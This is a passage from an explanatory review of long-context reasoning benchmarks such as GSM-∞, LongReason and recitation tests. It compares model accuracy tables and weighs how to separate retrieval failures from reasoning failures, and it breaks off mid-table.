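accuracy at *n* operations = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*k*(*n* − *m*)</sup>)

where *m* is the count at which accuracy is 50% and *k* sets how steep the fall is. Zhou and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the results of o1-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-7B on forward problems from the Medium set without filler. For all three, R² was above 0.98, which means that the curve accounted for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy.

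A constant error rate would produce a different curve. A model with an independent 3% chance of a mistake at each step would fall to 74% accuracy after ten steps, and its accuracy would drop fastest at the beginning. The S-shaped curve starts flat, which suggests that mistakes per step become more common as problems grow. The good fit is weaker evidence for any exact law, because a flexible S-shaped curve will closely match most results that start near 100% and end near zero.

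Without filler, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had an average score of 8,535 over the three sets, compared with 2,096 for GPT-4o and 618 for Llama 3.1 8B. On Hard problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy first fell below 50% at 100 operations, GPT-4o's at 18 and Llama's at 6.

Most models scored lower on reverse problems than on forward ones. In the Medium set, 17 of 18 models did better on forward problems, by about 600 points on average. GPT-4o scored 3,074 on forward problems and 1,953 on reverse ones, but DeepSeek-R1's two scores were only 14 points apart. In the Hard set, the average gap was about 150 points, and five models did better on reverse problems.

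The team also estimated how much it helps to give a model several attempts at each problem. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would have a 57% chance with eight attempts. For two small models, each doubling of the number of attempts added about the same number of points to the AUC, so steady gains required exponentially more computing. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt is correct is optimistic, because a user still has to work out which attempt is right.

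### What the added filler did to the scores

Zhou and colleagues tested ten models with filler, at total input lengths of 8K, 16K and 32K tokens. The table gives AUC scores for six of them, averaged over the Symbolic, Medium and Hard sets, and the share of the no-filler score that remained at 32K.

| Model | No filler | 8K | 16K | 32K | Share left at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 | 9% |
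| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 2,508 | 914 | 564 | 319 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,187 | 927 | 682 | 564 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,542 | 479 | 395 | 356 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 764 | 248 | 212 | 196 | 26% |

Without filler, DeepSeek-V3 scored well above Gemini 1.5 Pro, but at 32K Gemini's score was more than two and a half times DeepSeek's. A user with long inputs who chose between them by their scores on short problems would have picked the wrong model. Qwen2.5-7B kept the same share of its score as the 72B version, so the larger model was better at every length but no more resistant to filler.

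Most of the decline came at short lengths. By 8K, all ten models had lost more than half of their no-filler score, and Gemini lost only another 370 points between 8K and 32K. As with Levy and colleagues' 3,000-token inputs, a test that began at 8K would have missed the largest drop.

Long problems account for most of an AUC score, so DeepSeek-V3's 91% loss does not mean that it failed 91% of the easy problems it had previously solved. Three- and four-step problems, the usual size in GSM8K, can contribute at most about 200 of DeepSeek's 3,606 points, so a model could lose most of its score and still solve many of them. The score measures how difficult problems can get before a model fails, and filler lowered that limit drastically.

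The team did not test reasoning models with filler because it found them too slow or expensive. This is a serious gap, because three of the four models that scored highest without filler were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and o1-mini). Their long traces might let them check which statements matter, but the experiments did not test this.

### Later models on GSM-∞

As of November 2025, InfiniAILab's public results table, *GSM-Infinite-Leaderboard*, listed no model newer than o3-mini. Later scores come from other groups, which report ordinary accuracy instead of AUC. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on Hard problems with two to ten operations. The models saw five solved examples before answering.

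| Base model | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 50.4 | 45.2 | 32.6 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.5 | 38.8 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 37.7 | 33.7 | 31.5 | 29.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.6 | 26.1 | 16.0 | 8.8 |

The models' ranking again changed with input length. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp led at 16K and was third at 128K, while MiMo-V2-Flash moved from third to first. MiMo's developers attribute DeepSeek's decline to its sparse attention, which saves computation by connecting each token with only some of the earlier ones. Sparse attention can't be the only cause of such losses, since Kimi-K2 doesn't use it and lost a larger share of its accuracy.

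All four models solved between 91% and 93% of GSM8K problems. Kimi-K2 also scored 99.5% on a multi-needle test at 128K, but solved only 8.8% of the GSM-∞ problems at that length. A model can therefore be very good at short arithmetic and at finding out-of-place sentences, and still fail when it has to find and combine statements that all look alike. The report gives no score for the same Hard problems without filler, so it is unclear how much of the failure at 16K comes from the problems themselves.

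Models that write long reasoning traces may do much better. In *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro solved 87.1% of 500 GSM-∞ problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 47.4%, and Qwen3-32B solved 12.2%. The paper does not state the input length, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table. Training Qwen3-32B on questions about data tables raised its score to 23.4%, although the training data contained no zoo problems. The same method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score only from 9.0% to 9.6%.

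Since the generator is public, developers can also use it to make training data. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) did this openly, training models on problems of 2,000 to 3,300 tokens and testing them on 1,600 other problems from the same generator. New problems guard against memorised answers, but a high score from a model whose training data is unknown could still partly reflect training on the same templates.

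### More steps also mean more text

GSM-∞ sets the operation count and the input length separately, but it can't fully separate their effects. Without filler, a problem with 50 operations needs many more sentences than one with five, so the S-shaped fall in accuracy may come partly from the extra text. At a fixed 8K tokens, the problem with 50 operations contains more premises and less filler. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their hardest problems are much longer than those in difficult mathematics benchmarks, because problems limited to the four basic operations can be made harder only by adding steps.

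Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) designed a newer logic test with the same flaw and measured how much it mattered. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, they gave reasoning models sets of facts and rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and asked whether a statement followed from them. A problem's depth is the number of rules in the longest chain of its proof. Every fact and rule was relevant, so deeper problems were also longer (the correlation between depth and length was 0.97). A first statistical analysis attributed almost all of the decline in accuracy to length and found no significant effect of depth.

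The researchers then wrote 50 new programs and asked questions of different depths about each one, so the number of steps changed while the text stayed the same. The table shows average accuracy for four open models and the median input length for the original problems. For the shared programs, the median input length was 2,604 tokens at every depth.

| Depth | Original problems | Length of original problems (tokens) | Shared programs |
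|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

At depth 0, where the model only has to look up a fact, scores were 14 points lower with the longer text. With the length fixed, scores fell another 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10. Length and depth mattered about equally, and one of them was missing completely from the first analysis. The extra text consisted of similar-looking rules and facts, so the 14-point drop may reflect confusion with distractors as well as length. Zhou and colleagues' results probably mix the same effects, in proportions that can't be determined from their no-filler scores.

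This test also partly makes up for the missing reasoning models. On the original problems, GPT-5.5 was the best of eight models, but its accuracy fell to 67% at depth 20, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the other models were close to guessing beyond depth 10. These are logic puzzles with no filler, but they show that a reasoning trace does not by itself keep a model accurate when a long chain of premises fills the input.

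GSM-∞ is also limited by its artificial language. One sentence might set the number of newborns per eagle on one farm equal to the number of eagles on another. Real reports do not contain sentences like this, and a person would seldom have to read thousands of them. The team wrote the problems without language models so that it could generate unlimited problems with correct answers, but this made the text less varied. The program keeps the values in the core problem positive and below 1,000 but does not check the values in the filler. Zhou and colleagues noticed that strange filler values sometimes confused models, so some errors may come from odd numbers rather than from difficulty in choosing the relevant statements.

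### LongReason: short questions spread over several passages

*LongReason* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from questions that people wrote, which makes its language more natural. Its 794 multiple-choice questions consist of 167 mathematical word problems, 347 logic questions and 280 reading comprehension questions. Each takes at least two reasoning steps, and the average is 4.5.

Researchers at ByteDance collected short questions from the internet and used a language model to reword them, so that models would be less likely to recognise them. GPT-4o then separated each question into a background passage and a final query, which had to include a clue to the right passage, such as a character's name. GPT-4o also expanded the background into several independent passages, each containing one piece of information, and checked that the meaning had not changed. A model rewrote texts from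 the Pile, a large public collection, in a similar style, and the researchers then placed the passages at random positions among them. Building the set cost less than $200.

The two short-input baselines are the original question and the expanded version, which has all the new passages but no filler. Comparing them shows how much the rewriting alone lowers accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models, with the query at the end of the input. Guessing would score about 25%.

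| Model | Original | Expanded | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.4 | 84.1 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 85.6 | 77.3 | 74.9 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.2 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 69.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 78.2 | 73.0 | 68.5 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 74.3 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4 | 73.0 | 66.3 | 62.2 | 54.2 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro lost six points when the questions were rewritten and another six when the input grew to 8K. Extending the input from 8K to 128K did not lower its score further. GPT-4o lost 12 points between the expanded version and 128K, but fewer than two of those between 32K and 128K, the range that MATHHAY covers. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, lost 15 points between 64K and 128K.

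Ling and colleagues checked 20 questions that Gemini answered correctly in the original form and wrongly in the expanded form. Three had become ambiguous or contained an error, so faulty rewriting explains only a small part of that loss. Spreading the information out may explain more, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on logic and mathematics questions when the key passages were scattered through the input than when they were together. Gemini also scored 12 points lower at 128K when the query came before the passages than when it came after them.

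LongReason's filler matches its premises in style but not in subject. A search for the name in the query would probably find many of the key passages, so this filler is easy to remove by the standard of Zhou and colleagues' experiment, though LongReason did not test a retriever. The smaller losses on LongReason fit the idea that models cope better with unrelated text than with distractors, but the two benchmarks also differ in their questions, scores and number of steps, so comparing them can't show whether the idea is right.

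The researchers also read 20 of Gemini's wrong answers at 128K and found that only three had left out critical information from the input. They classed the other 17 as reasoning errors. In one, Gemini correctly listed four facts showing that David scored at least as high as Charlie on a test, then chose Charlie as the top scorer. It had answered correctly when given the short question.

However, the sample does not show that length mainly causes reasoning errors. Gemini got 21.2% of the questions wrong at 128K and 15.9% wrong in the expanded version with no filler. If those were mostly the same questions, around 15 of the 20 errors in the sample would have happened without the filler. The other five or so could include all three retrieval failures. To test what kind of errors length causes, a study would need to sample only questions that Gemini solved without filler but missed at 128K.

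## How a wrong answer is traced to retrieval or to reasoning

Ling and colleagues sorted Gemini's wrong answers on LongReason by whether the model had missed a fact or misused one. They counted an error as a reasoning failure only if the model had found and correctly read every premise. If a model finds only four of the five numbers in Mrs. Lim's milk problem and gives a wrong answer, the error is therefore a retrieval failure, even if the model calculates correctly with those four.

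Suppose a model solving the Natalia problem writes that half of 48 is 26 and answers 74. This is a reasoning failure, because the model had both premises and divided wrongly. If it answers 90 because it used Natasha's number, that is a retrieval failure. If it writes "48 in April and 96 in May", it may have misread "half as many", or understood the phrase and then doubled by mistake. Even a reasoning trace therefore doesn't always show which kind of failure occurred, and without one the researcher sees only the final number.

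### What two averages can show

Problems fall into two groups, those where the model found every premise and those where it did not. Overall accuracy is the weighted average of the accuracy in the two groups:

accuracy = P(found) × P(correct if found) + P(not found) × P(correct if not found)

P(found) is the share of problems for which the model found every premise. P(correct if found) measures how well it reasons with them. P(correct if not found) is the share of the other problems that it still answers correctly, whether by a lucky guess, by remembering the answer from training or through mistakes that cancel out.

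Researchers often measure P(found) in one run, by asking the model to repeat the premises, and accuracy in another. This leaves one equation with two unknowns. P(correct if not found) could be anything from 0% to 100%, and those two extremes set the limits for P(correct if found):

- The upper limit is accuracy / P(found), which assumes that the model never succeeds without the premises.
- The lower limit is (accuracy − P(not found)) / P(found), which assumes that it always does.

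If a model finds the premises 97% of the time and answers 66% of the problems correctly, its accuracy when it finds the premises is between 63/97 and 66/97, or 65% and 68%. It therefore fails about a third of the problems even when it has the premises. If it answers 90% of the problems correctly on short inputs, most of the loss on long inputs must come from reasoning.

If a model finds the premises in 60% of runs and answers 50% of runs correctly, its accuracy when it has found the premises could be anywhere from 17% (10/60) to 83% (50/60). The model may reason well but often miss a premise, or it may reason badly and guess well. Two separate averages therefore show clearly whether errors come from retrieval or reasoning only when retrieval is nearly perfect. Otherwise, researchers have to record for each run both whether the model found the premises and whether it answered correctly.

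Knowing how easy the answers are to guess can narrow the range. A model can rarely guess a total of invented sales figures it has not seen, so the second model's true value would be close to 83%. On a test with four options, where guessing gives 25%, it would be (50 − 10)/60, or 67%. All these calculations assume that the model finds the premises as often while solving a problem as when it is asked for them.

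### Giving the model only the needed text

The short-input baseline rules out the possibility that the problem is too hard for the model or that its answer key is wrong. It doesn't show how often the model could answer with no text at all. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, therefore adds a condition without evidence and calculates how much of the possible gain the model keeps:

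share recovered = (score with the full input − score with no evidence) / (score with only the needed text − score with no evidence)

For example, two models might each score 60% with the full input and 90% with only the needed text. If the first scores 10% with no evidence, it recovers 50 of a possible 80 points, or 63%. If the second scores 50% with no evidence, it recovers 10 of 40 points, or 25%. Subtracting the no-evidence score matters for tests like MATHHAY, which use real figures that a model may remember. Xia also warns that a model could score higher with the full input than with only the needed text, because the people who selected that text may have left out a helpful sentence.

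Retesting a model without the filler does not show why its accuracy fell on the long input. Removing the filler shortens the input, takes away any distractors and brings the premises closer to the question, all at once. A model that recovers may have had trouble finding the premises, or it may have found them and reasoned worse because of the surrounding text.

Supplying the evidence in stages gives more detail about where an answer went wrong. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) had doctoral students write science questions from recent theoretical papers, then gave 14 models different amounts of help answering them.

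| Given with the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% |
| A list of the necessary concepts | 75.4% |
| The relevant documents | 62.9% |
| The relevant documents and distractor documents | 51.2% |

Replacing the list with documents lowered scores by 12.5 points, and adding distractor documents lowered them by another 11.7. With all the documents, the models did worse on average than with none. They also failed about a quarter of the questions when they had every concept, which looks like a reasoning failure.

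However, that last figure is inflated because the team generally kept questions that a model answered wrongly at least once in three attempts with the concepts supplied. The models' searching may also not account for all of the losses from documents. The team shortened long texts to 30,000 characters by cutting out the middle, which may have removed some needed concepts.

To separate finding the right page from reading it correctly, *DocScope* (2026) gave four models the right pages of long documents, then marked the right regions of those pages, and then supplied the facts. Supplying the facts raised accuracy the most for every model, while marking the regions helped little. Even with the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.0% and the much smaller Ministral3-8B scored 78.6%, so the models still differed in reasoning.

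*VELD-QA* (2026) compares a model's score when it receives only the right pages with its score when an external retriever picks three pages. When those three included all the right pages, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Missing a page and misreading a value both count as retrieval failures under the definition used here, but a better search would correct only the first.

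### Asking the model to recite the premises

Du and colleagues asked models to solve a problem in a long input and, in a separate run, to repeat the problem word for word. An exact copy shows that the model can access the text at that length. The researchers used this test to look for accuracy losses that remain when models recite the problem almost perfectly.

Exact matching counts a single wrong character as a failure. A model that changes a comma may still have retrieved every number it needs, so this scoring can overstate retrieval failures.

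A more serious objection is that reciting a premise on request does not show that the model used it while solving the problem. The request specifies what to look for, whereas solving the problem requires the model to identify which facts it needs and return to them at the right moment. Asking for the recitation and the solution in the same run would record both, but it would also change the test by giving the model a fresh copy of the premises just before the calculation.

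*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measures attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one, instead of making a request of the model. Five small models had to look up a four-digit code in inputs that sometimes contained rival codes. In each of 126,473 trials, Liu recorded how much attention fell on the sentence containing the correct code and the probability the model assigned to that code.

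Attention on the sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while input length accounted for only 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B began to fail abruptly only after its attention on the sentence had fallen to about half its level in a short input.

Liu's method records attention and answers on the same run, but it shows only that they vary together, because Liu did not change the attention to see whether the answers changed. In trials without a rival code, where losses were small, attention explained no more than 10% of the variation. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the task needed no calculation, so the measure has yet to prove useful for reasoning failures.

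### Repeating the problem at the end

A researcher can also leave the problem in the middle of the filler and add a second copy at the end. If accuracy recovers, as it did at 8K tokens for all nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the filler has not made the model generally unable to solve such problems. But the second copy removes both the need to search for the problem and the need to reason over distant text, so the recovery doesn't show which one caused the errors. The copy also puts the whole problem in one place, so researchers can learn little from this control about problems whose premises are scattered through a file.

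If a model's wrong answer matches the answer to another problem in the filler, the model has probably taken its facts from the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues checked for such matches. For the first five models they tested, 76% of the errors matched when the problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches will be coincidences, because the answers to school problems are often small whole numbers.

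### Supplying an intermediate result

In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) gave models a list of several hundred or more entries, each with a number as its key and a random string as its value, and asked them to copy the value for one key. The prompt states the key in the direct version, while in the other version the model has to solve a mathematics problem to find it. In one example, *x* = 64/1 + 64 × 44, so the model must look up entry 2880 and copy its ten-character value.

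The researchers then selected problems where the model had solved the mathematics correctly. They used another model to find where the tested model first tried to look up the value, and cut off its text there. They then inserted the correct key and the beginning of the entry exactly as it appeared in the list, so the tested model only had to copy the rest. This rules out a wrong calculation, a forgotten key and uncertainty about the entry's format as causes of error. The table gives average accuracy for inputs of 4K to 32K tokens.

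| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after mathematics | Correct key supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2% | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| ProLong 8B | 79.5% | 7.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1% | 32.0% | 32.8% |

Every model was much worse at retrieving a value after reasoning than by direct lookup, although accuracy on the mathematics stayed high. Supplying the key closed at most a quarter of the gap, and none of it for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. At 64K to 128K tokens, Llama scored 25.5% on direct lookup, 2.2% after mathematics and 7.9% with the key supplied. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to copy the value correctly, even when the model had the correct key.

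Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the text a model writes while reasoning acts as a distractor, but the amount of that text can't be the whole explanation. Compared with direct lookup, ProLong wrote only 91 more tokens on average and had the largest fall, while R1-Distill wrote almost 2,000 fewer and still lost 29 points. R1-Distill also made an error that was neither in search nor in calculation. On short inputs, when it had solved the equation, it went on to look up the value only 41% of the time.

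These results complicate the picture of a model that first collects the premises and then reasons with them. Llama usually solved the equation and then failed to copy the value. Its direct lookup score of 80.6% is too high to use as P(found), because the model retrieves much less reliably after it has been reasoning. With that score and an accuracy of 27.1%, the accuracy limits would put P(correct if found) between 10% and 34%, which would wrongly suggest very poor reasoning.

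Ordinary multi-step problems can also require retrieval in the middle of reasoning. In the newborn problem from GSM-∞, the solver learns that it needs the number of owls in Bundle Ranch only after working back from the question through several other quantities. The model also has to look back at its own reasoning trace. In *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), researchers disabled retrieval heads, the parts of a model that copy information from earlier text. In some of the sample outputs, the model lost track of its own chain of reasoning, so a retrieval failure can look like a reasoning error.

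Training can reduce the drop in performance that Whitecross and Rahimi found. They taught models to pause during reasoning and copy a passage from the input, using software that allows only exact copies. On short inputs, Qwen2.5-7B's score on lookup after mathematics rose from 23.0% to 97.6%. Across all input lengths, the model averaged 92.8% with this software and 72.1% when trained without it. The training data included this task, so the gains on other problems may be smaller. Premises in most mathematics problems are also probably easier to copy than the ten random characters used in the lists, because each premise is a short number in a meaningful sentence.

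### Requiring cited evidence

Researchers can ask a model to name the lines that support its answer, so that the evidence and the answer come from the same run. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, using questions about news articles. Each question needs two to four facts from different articles. The input had numbered lines and contained every relevant article plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. The first three rows of the table are based on 50 questions, and the last on 200.

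| Model | Correct | Cited every necessary line | Both | Correct if all cited | Correct if not all cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 36% | 28% | 78% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 10% | 8% | 80% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 40% | 28% | 70% | 83% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.5% | 35% | 30% | 86% | 90% |

The last two columns follow from the first three. GPT-5 cited all the listed evidence in 36% of its answers, and was right in 78% of those and 91% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.36 × 78% + 0.64 × 91% = 86%. All four models were more accurate when their citations were incomplete. This is more plausibly because they often found facts without citing them, or did not need every line on the researchers' list, than because they reasoned better without the evidence. Recording the evidence with the answer therefore helps separate retrieval errors from reasoning errors only if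 the citations reliably show what the model found.

A correct citation can mislead too, because a model may write its answer first and then attach a passage that fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite a document that says so without having relied on it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) estimated that about one in seven citations was of this kind on questions based on Wikipedia. This is less likely in mathematics tests that use invented numbers, because the model can't have learned those numbers in training.

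Asking a model for citations also changes the performance that the citations are supposed to explain. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the news questions from 68% to 82% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 75% to 54%. For mathematics problems, a program could check less intrusively by searching the reasoning trace for the necessary numbers. In Mrs. Lim's problem, these are 68, 82, 18, 24 and 3.50. But a missing number would not prove that the model had missed the premise, because a model may do part of the work without writing it down.

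### The case that finding the evidence is the main bottleneck

Banerjee and colleagues compared models that received all the relevant articles with models that received passages an external retriever had picked from the full collection of 609 articles. The retriever ranked 6,296 short passages by how similar they were in meaning to the question. The table shows accuracy when the models also had to cite their evidence.

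| Input | Questions with every fact in the input | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 retrieved passages | 28% | 60% | 48% | 44% |
| 200 retrieved passages | 90% | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| All relevant articles and 20 others | 100% | 86% | 82% | 78% |

The models scored 26 to 34 points lower with ten passages than with all the relevant articles. Across all 2,255 questions, the top ten passages contained at least one necessary fact for 82% but every necessary fact for only 19%. Using 200 passages recovered between half and three quarters of the lost accuracy.

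The comparison favours the models that received the articles, because their input always contained the right ones, while the retriever had to search for them among 609. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the gap as the effect of searching the whole collection. The test also had just 50 questions, so each answer changes a score by two points.

In a fairer comparison on questions about scientific papers, both methods used the same 11 papers. On answerable questions, five models scored 5 to 13 points higher out of 100 when they read all the papers than when they used the better of two retrieval methods. Some of the retrieval failures were easy to prevent. In a larger collection, adding the paper's title to each passage raised the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten results from 43.5% to 61.0%.

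*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses more directly whether a model that reads the whole input fails more often at finding facts or at reasoning with them. The base model, Qwen3-30B, scored 45.0% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, and 63.0% when the researchers supplied selected evidence. Choosing the best of several pieces of evidence the model had extracted also helped, but choosing the best of several lines of reasoning did not. The researchers conclude that extracting the evidence is the decisive bottleneck.

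The supplied evidence was selected by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that had seen the correct answer, so the selection may have pointed towards that answer. The failure to gain from better reasoning is also weak evidence, because more than 96% of the lines of reasoning agreed in meaning once the supplied evidence was fixed, which left little to choose between. Even with that evidence, the model still got 37% of the questions wrong.

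*Chain-of-Memory* (2026) reports the opposite balance on questions about past conversations, labelling 74.6% of errors as reasoning failures and 25.4% as retrieval failures. But its reasoning category includes cases where the model had the right text and failed to extract the information from it. Some of those are retrieval failures by the definition used here. Part of the disagreement about the main bottleneck therefore comes from defining retrieval and reasoning differently.

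Finding every fact is difficult in question answering and should be in mathematics too, where missing one probably does more harm. With ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of the news questions correctly although only 28% had every listed fact in the input, so it answered at least 32% of the questions correctly with a fact missing. In a math problem, however, a solver without Natalia's April sales in its input has almost no chance of finding the total.

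The high accuracy with all the articles present applies less well to long calculations, because the news questions require comparing or connecting a few facts and involve much less calculation than a GSM-∞ problem with 20 operations. Banerjee and colleagues also tested questions that connect two facts hidden among thousands of unrelated ones, such as which product a company based in Mumbai launched. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% correctly at every length up to a million characters. This is good evidence that strong models can find and join two distinctive facts in a very long input, but little evidence about whether they can carry out a long calculation with those facts.

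## What length does when every premise has been found

A model may calculate less accurately from a long input than from a short one, even when it finds every premise. Researchers test this by making the premises so easy to find that any loss of accuracy probably has another cause.

In one version of a 2024 true-or-false test, Levy and colleagues used no irrelevant text. They lengthened the input to as many as 3,000 tokens by repeating the two paragraphs with the key facts in turn. All five models became less accurate, although they could hardly miss a fact that appeared about a dozen times. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than they did with irrelevant filler. Few real documents contain this kind of repetition, so the odd format may explain some of the loss.

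Some of the errors in the study were not mistakes in logic. As inputs grew, some models more often replied that the text lacked enough information, favoured the answer "false", or answered before writing the required reasoning steps. Their reasoning traces also left out key facts more often, and the odds of a wrong answer were about three times as high when a fact was missing from the trace. The researchers did not separately test whether the models could find the facts, so it is unclear how much of the 24-point average drop came from reasoning.

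### Premises first, question last

Du and colleagues added that separate test. Their inputs start with all the premises in one block, continue with filler, and end with the question, as when someone in a long chat asks about something from the beginning. They put the premises first because models usually find information easily at the start of an input. The tasks were GSM8K problems, multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, short programming tasks, and sums. For the sums, the input lists the values of 50 variables and the model has to add three of them.

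In one of their examples, a model failed even though it had every premise. The task was to find x3, given that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 blank spaces, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then replied that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

The table compares accuracy with exact recitation. The filler was Paul Graham's essays, and all figures are percentages.

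| Model and task | Measure | No filler | 7,500 tokens | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | correct answer | 87.8 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| | exact recitation | 99.1 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 89.0 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | correct answer | 70.6 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 36.4 |
| | exact recitation | 95.3 | 96.6 | 93.4 | 84.6 |
| Mistral 7B, sums | correct answer | 68 | 24 | 21 | 2 |
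| | exact recitation | 100 | 98 | 96 | 99 |

Mistral's GSM8K results are good evidence that long inputs reduce accuracy even when the model can retrieve the problem. At 15,000 tokens, it recited 93.4% of the problems perfectly but solved only 41.7%, so its accuracy on the problems it could recite was at most 45%. Llama's results on the same problems are much less clear, because its recitation score fell more than its accuracy at 7,500 tokens and almost as much at 30,000.

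The gap is widest for the sums, but they test selecting the right values as well as adding them. The other 47 variables are distractors, and a model that can recite the whole list may still pick a wrong value from it when adding.

A high recitation score may also overstate what a model can find in the middle of a calculation, since Whitecross and Rahimi found that models copy from their input less reliably after reasoning. The recitation prompt told the model to answer the question after reciting, but the results don't include the accuracy of those answers. That accuracy could have shown, for each problem, whether a model that recited the premises correctly also solved it.

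The block of premises in the GSM8K test includes worked steps as well as the problem. These steps can't simply have provided the answers, or the models would have scored close to 100% without filler. But they did provide part of the reasoning, so the losses may differ from those on the plain problems.

### Blank space and hidden tokens

Essays can distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, and then with tokens hidden by an attention mask. The mask sets the attention weights of those tokens to zero, so their content can't affect the answer.

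The hidden tokens still take up positions. If the premises end at position 150 and 30,000 hidden tokens follow, the question starts at position 30,151. Liu repeated the experiment and got the same effect by deleting the filler and adding its length to the position numbers of everything after it.

Position numbers matter because Llama and many other models use them to calculate attention. In their method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), the score that determines a token's weight depends on its distance from the token that is looking back at it. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, give a formula for this score that is equivalent to

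score at distance *m* = sum over *n* of *a*<sub>*n*</sub> cos(*m* ω<sub>*n*</sub> + φ<sub>*n*</sub>)

The content of the two tokens determines *a*<sub>*n*</sub> and φ<sub>*n*</sub>, while ω<sub>*n*</sub> is a fixed rotation speed. With Llama 3's settings, the fastest component makes more than 5,200 turns over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. Moving a premise 30,000 tokens away therefore changes its score, even if the model attends to nothing in between.

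The next table shows how many percentage points each model lost on GSM8K with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

| Filler | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays between premises and question | 12.3 | 34.2 |
| Blank space between premises and question | 7.0 | 30.0 |
| Blank space before the whole problem | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Hidden tokens between premises and question | 19.6 | 15.1 |

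Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, but hiding tokens tests the effect of a gap more than the effect of a large number of tokens. The formula contains only the distance between two tokens. If the hidden tokens came before the whole problem, the distances within the problem would be the same as in the short input, and the model would give practically the same answers.

Putting 30,000 tokens of blank space before the problem lengthens the input but keeps the premises next to the question. Both models still lost 7 to 8 points, so a gap between premises and question can't be the only cause. The spaces themselves may have caused the drop, since they take some of the attention.

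Llama lost fewer points with the filler tokens hidden than with essays at 15,000 tokens (4.3 against 9.0), but more at 30,000. If hiding the filler only removed a distraction, Llama should have lost less at both lengths, so hiding it may itself hurt performance.

Liu's four-digit code test supports this. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or copies of one sentence. At 32K tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible and 48% to 54% of the time when it was hidden. Liu's explanation is that hidden tokens create long jumps in position that don't occur in training. The effect varies by model and was much weaker in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

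Liu also found losses of 11 to 18 points on MMLU with 30,000 hidden tokens, so the original result was not limited to Du and colleagues' models. A smaller comparison on MMLU tested Qwen2.5-1.5B with 4,096 tokens of different kinds of filler.

| Filler | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
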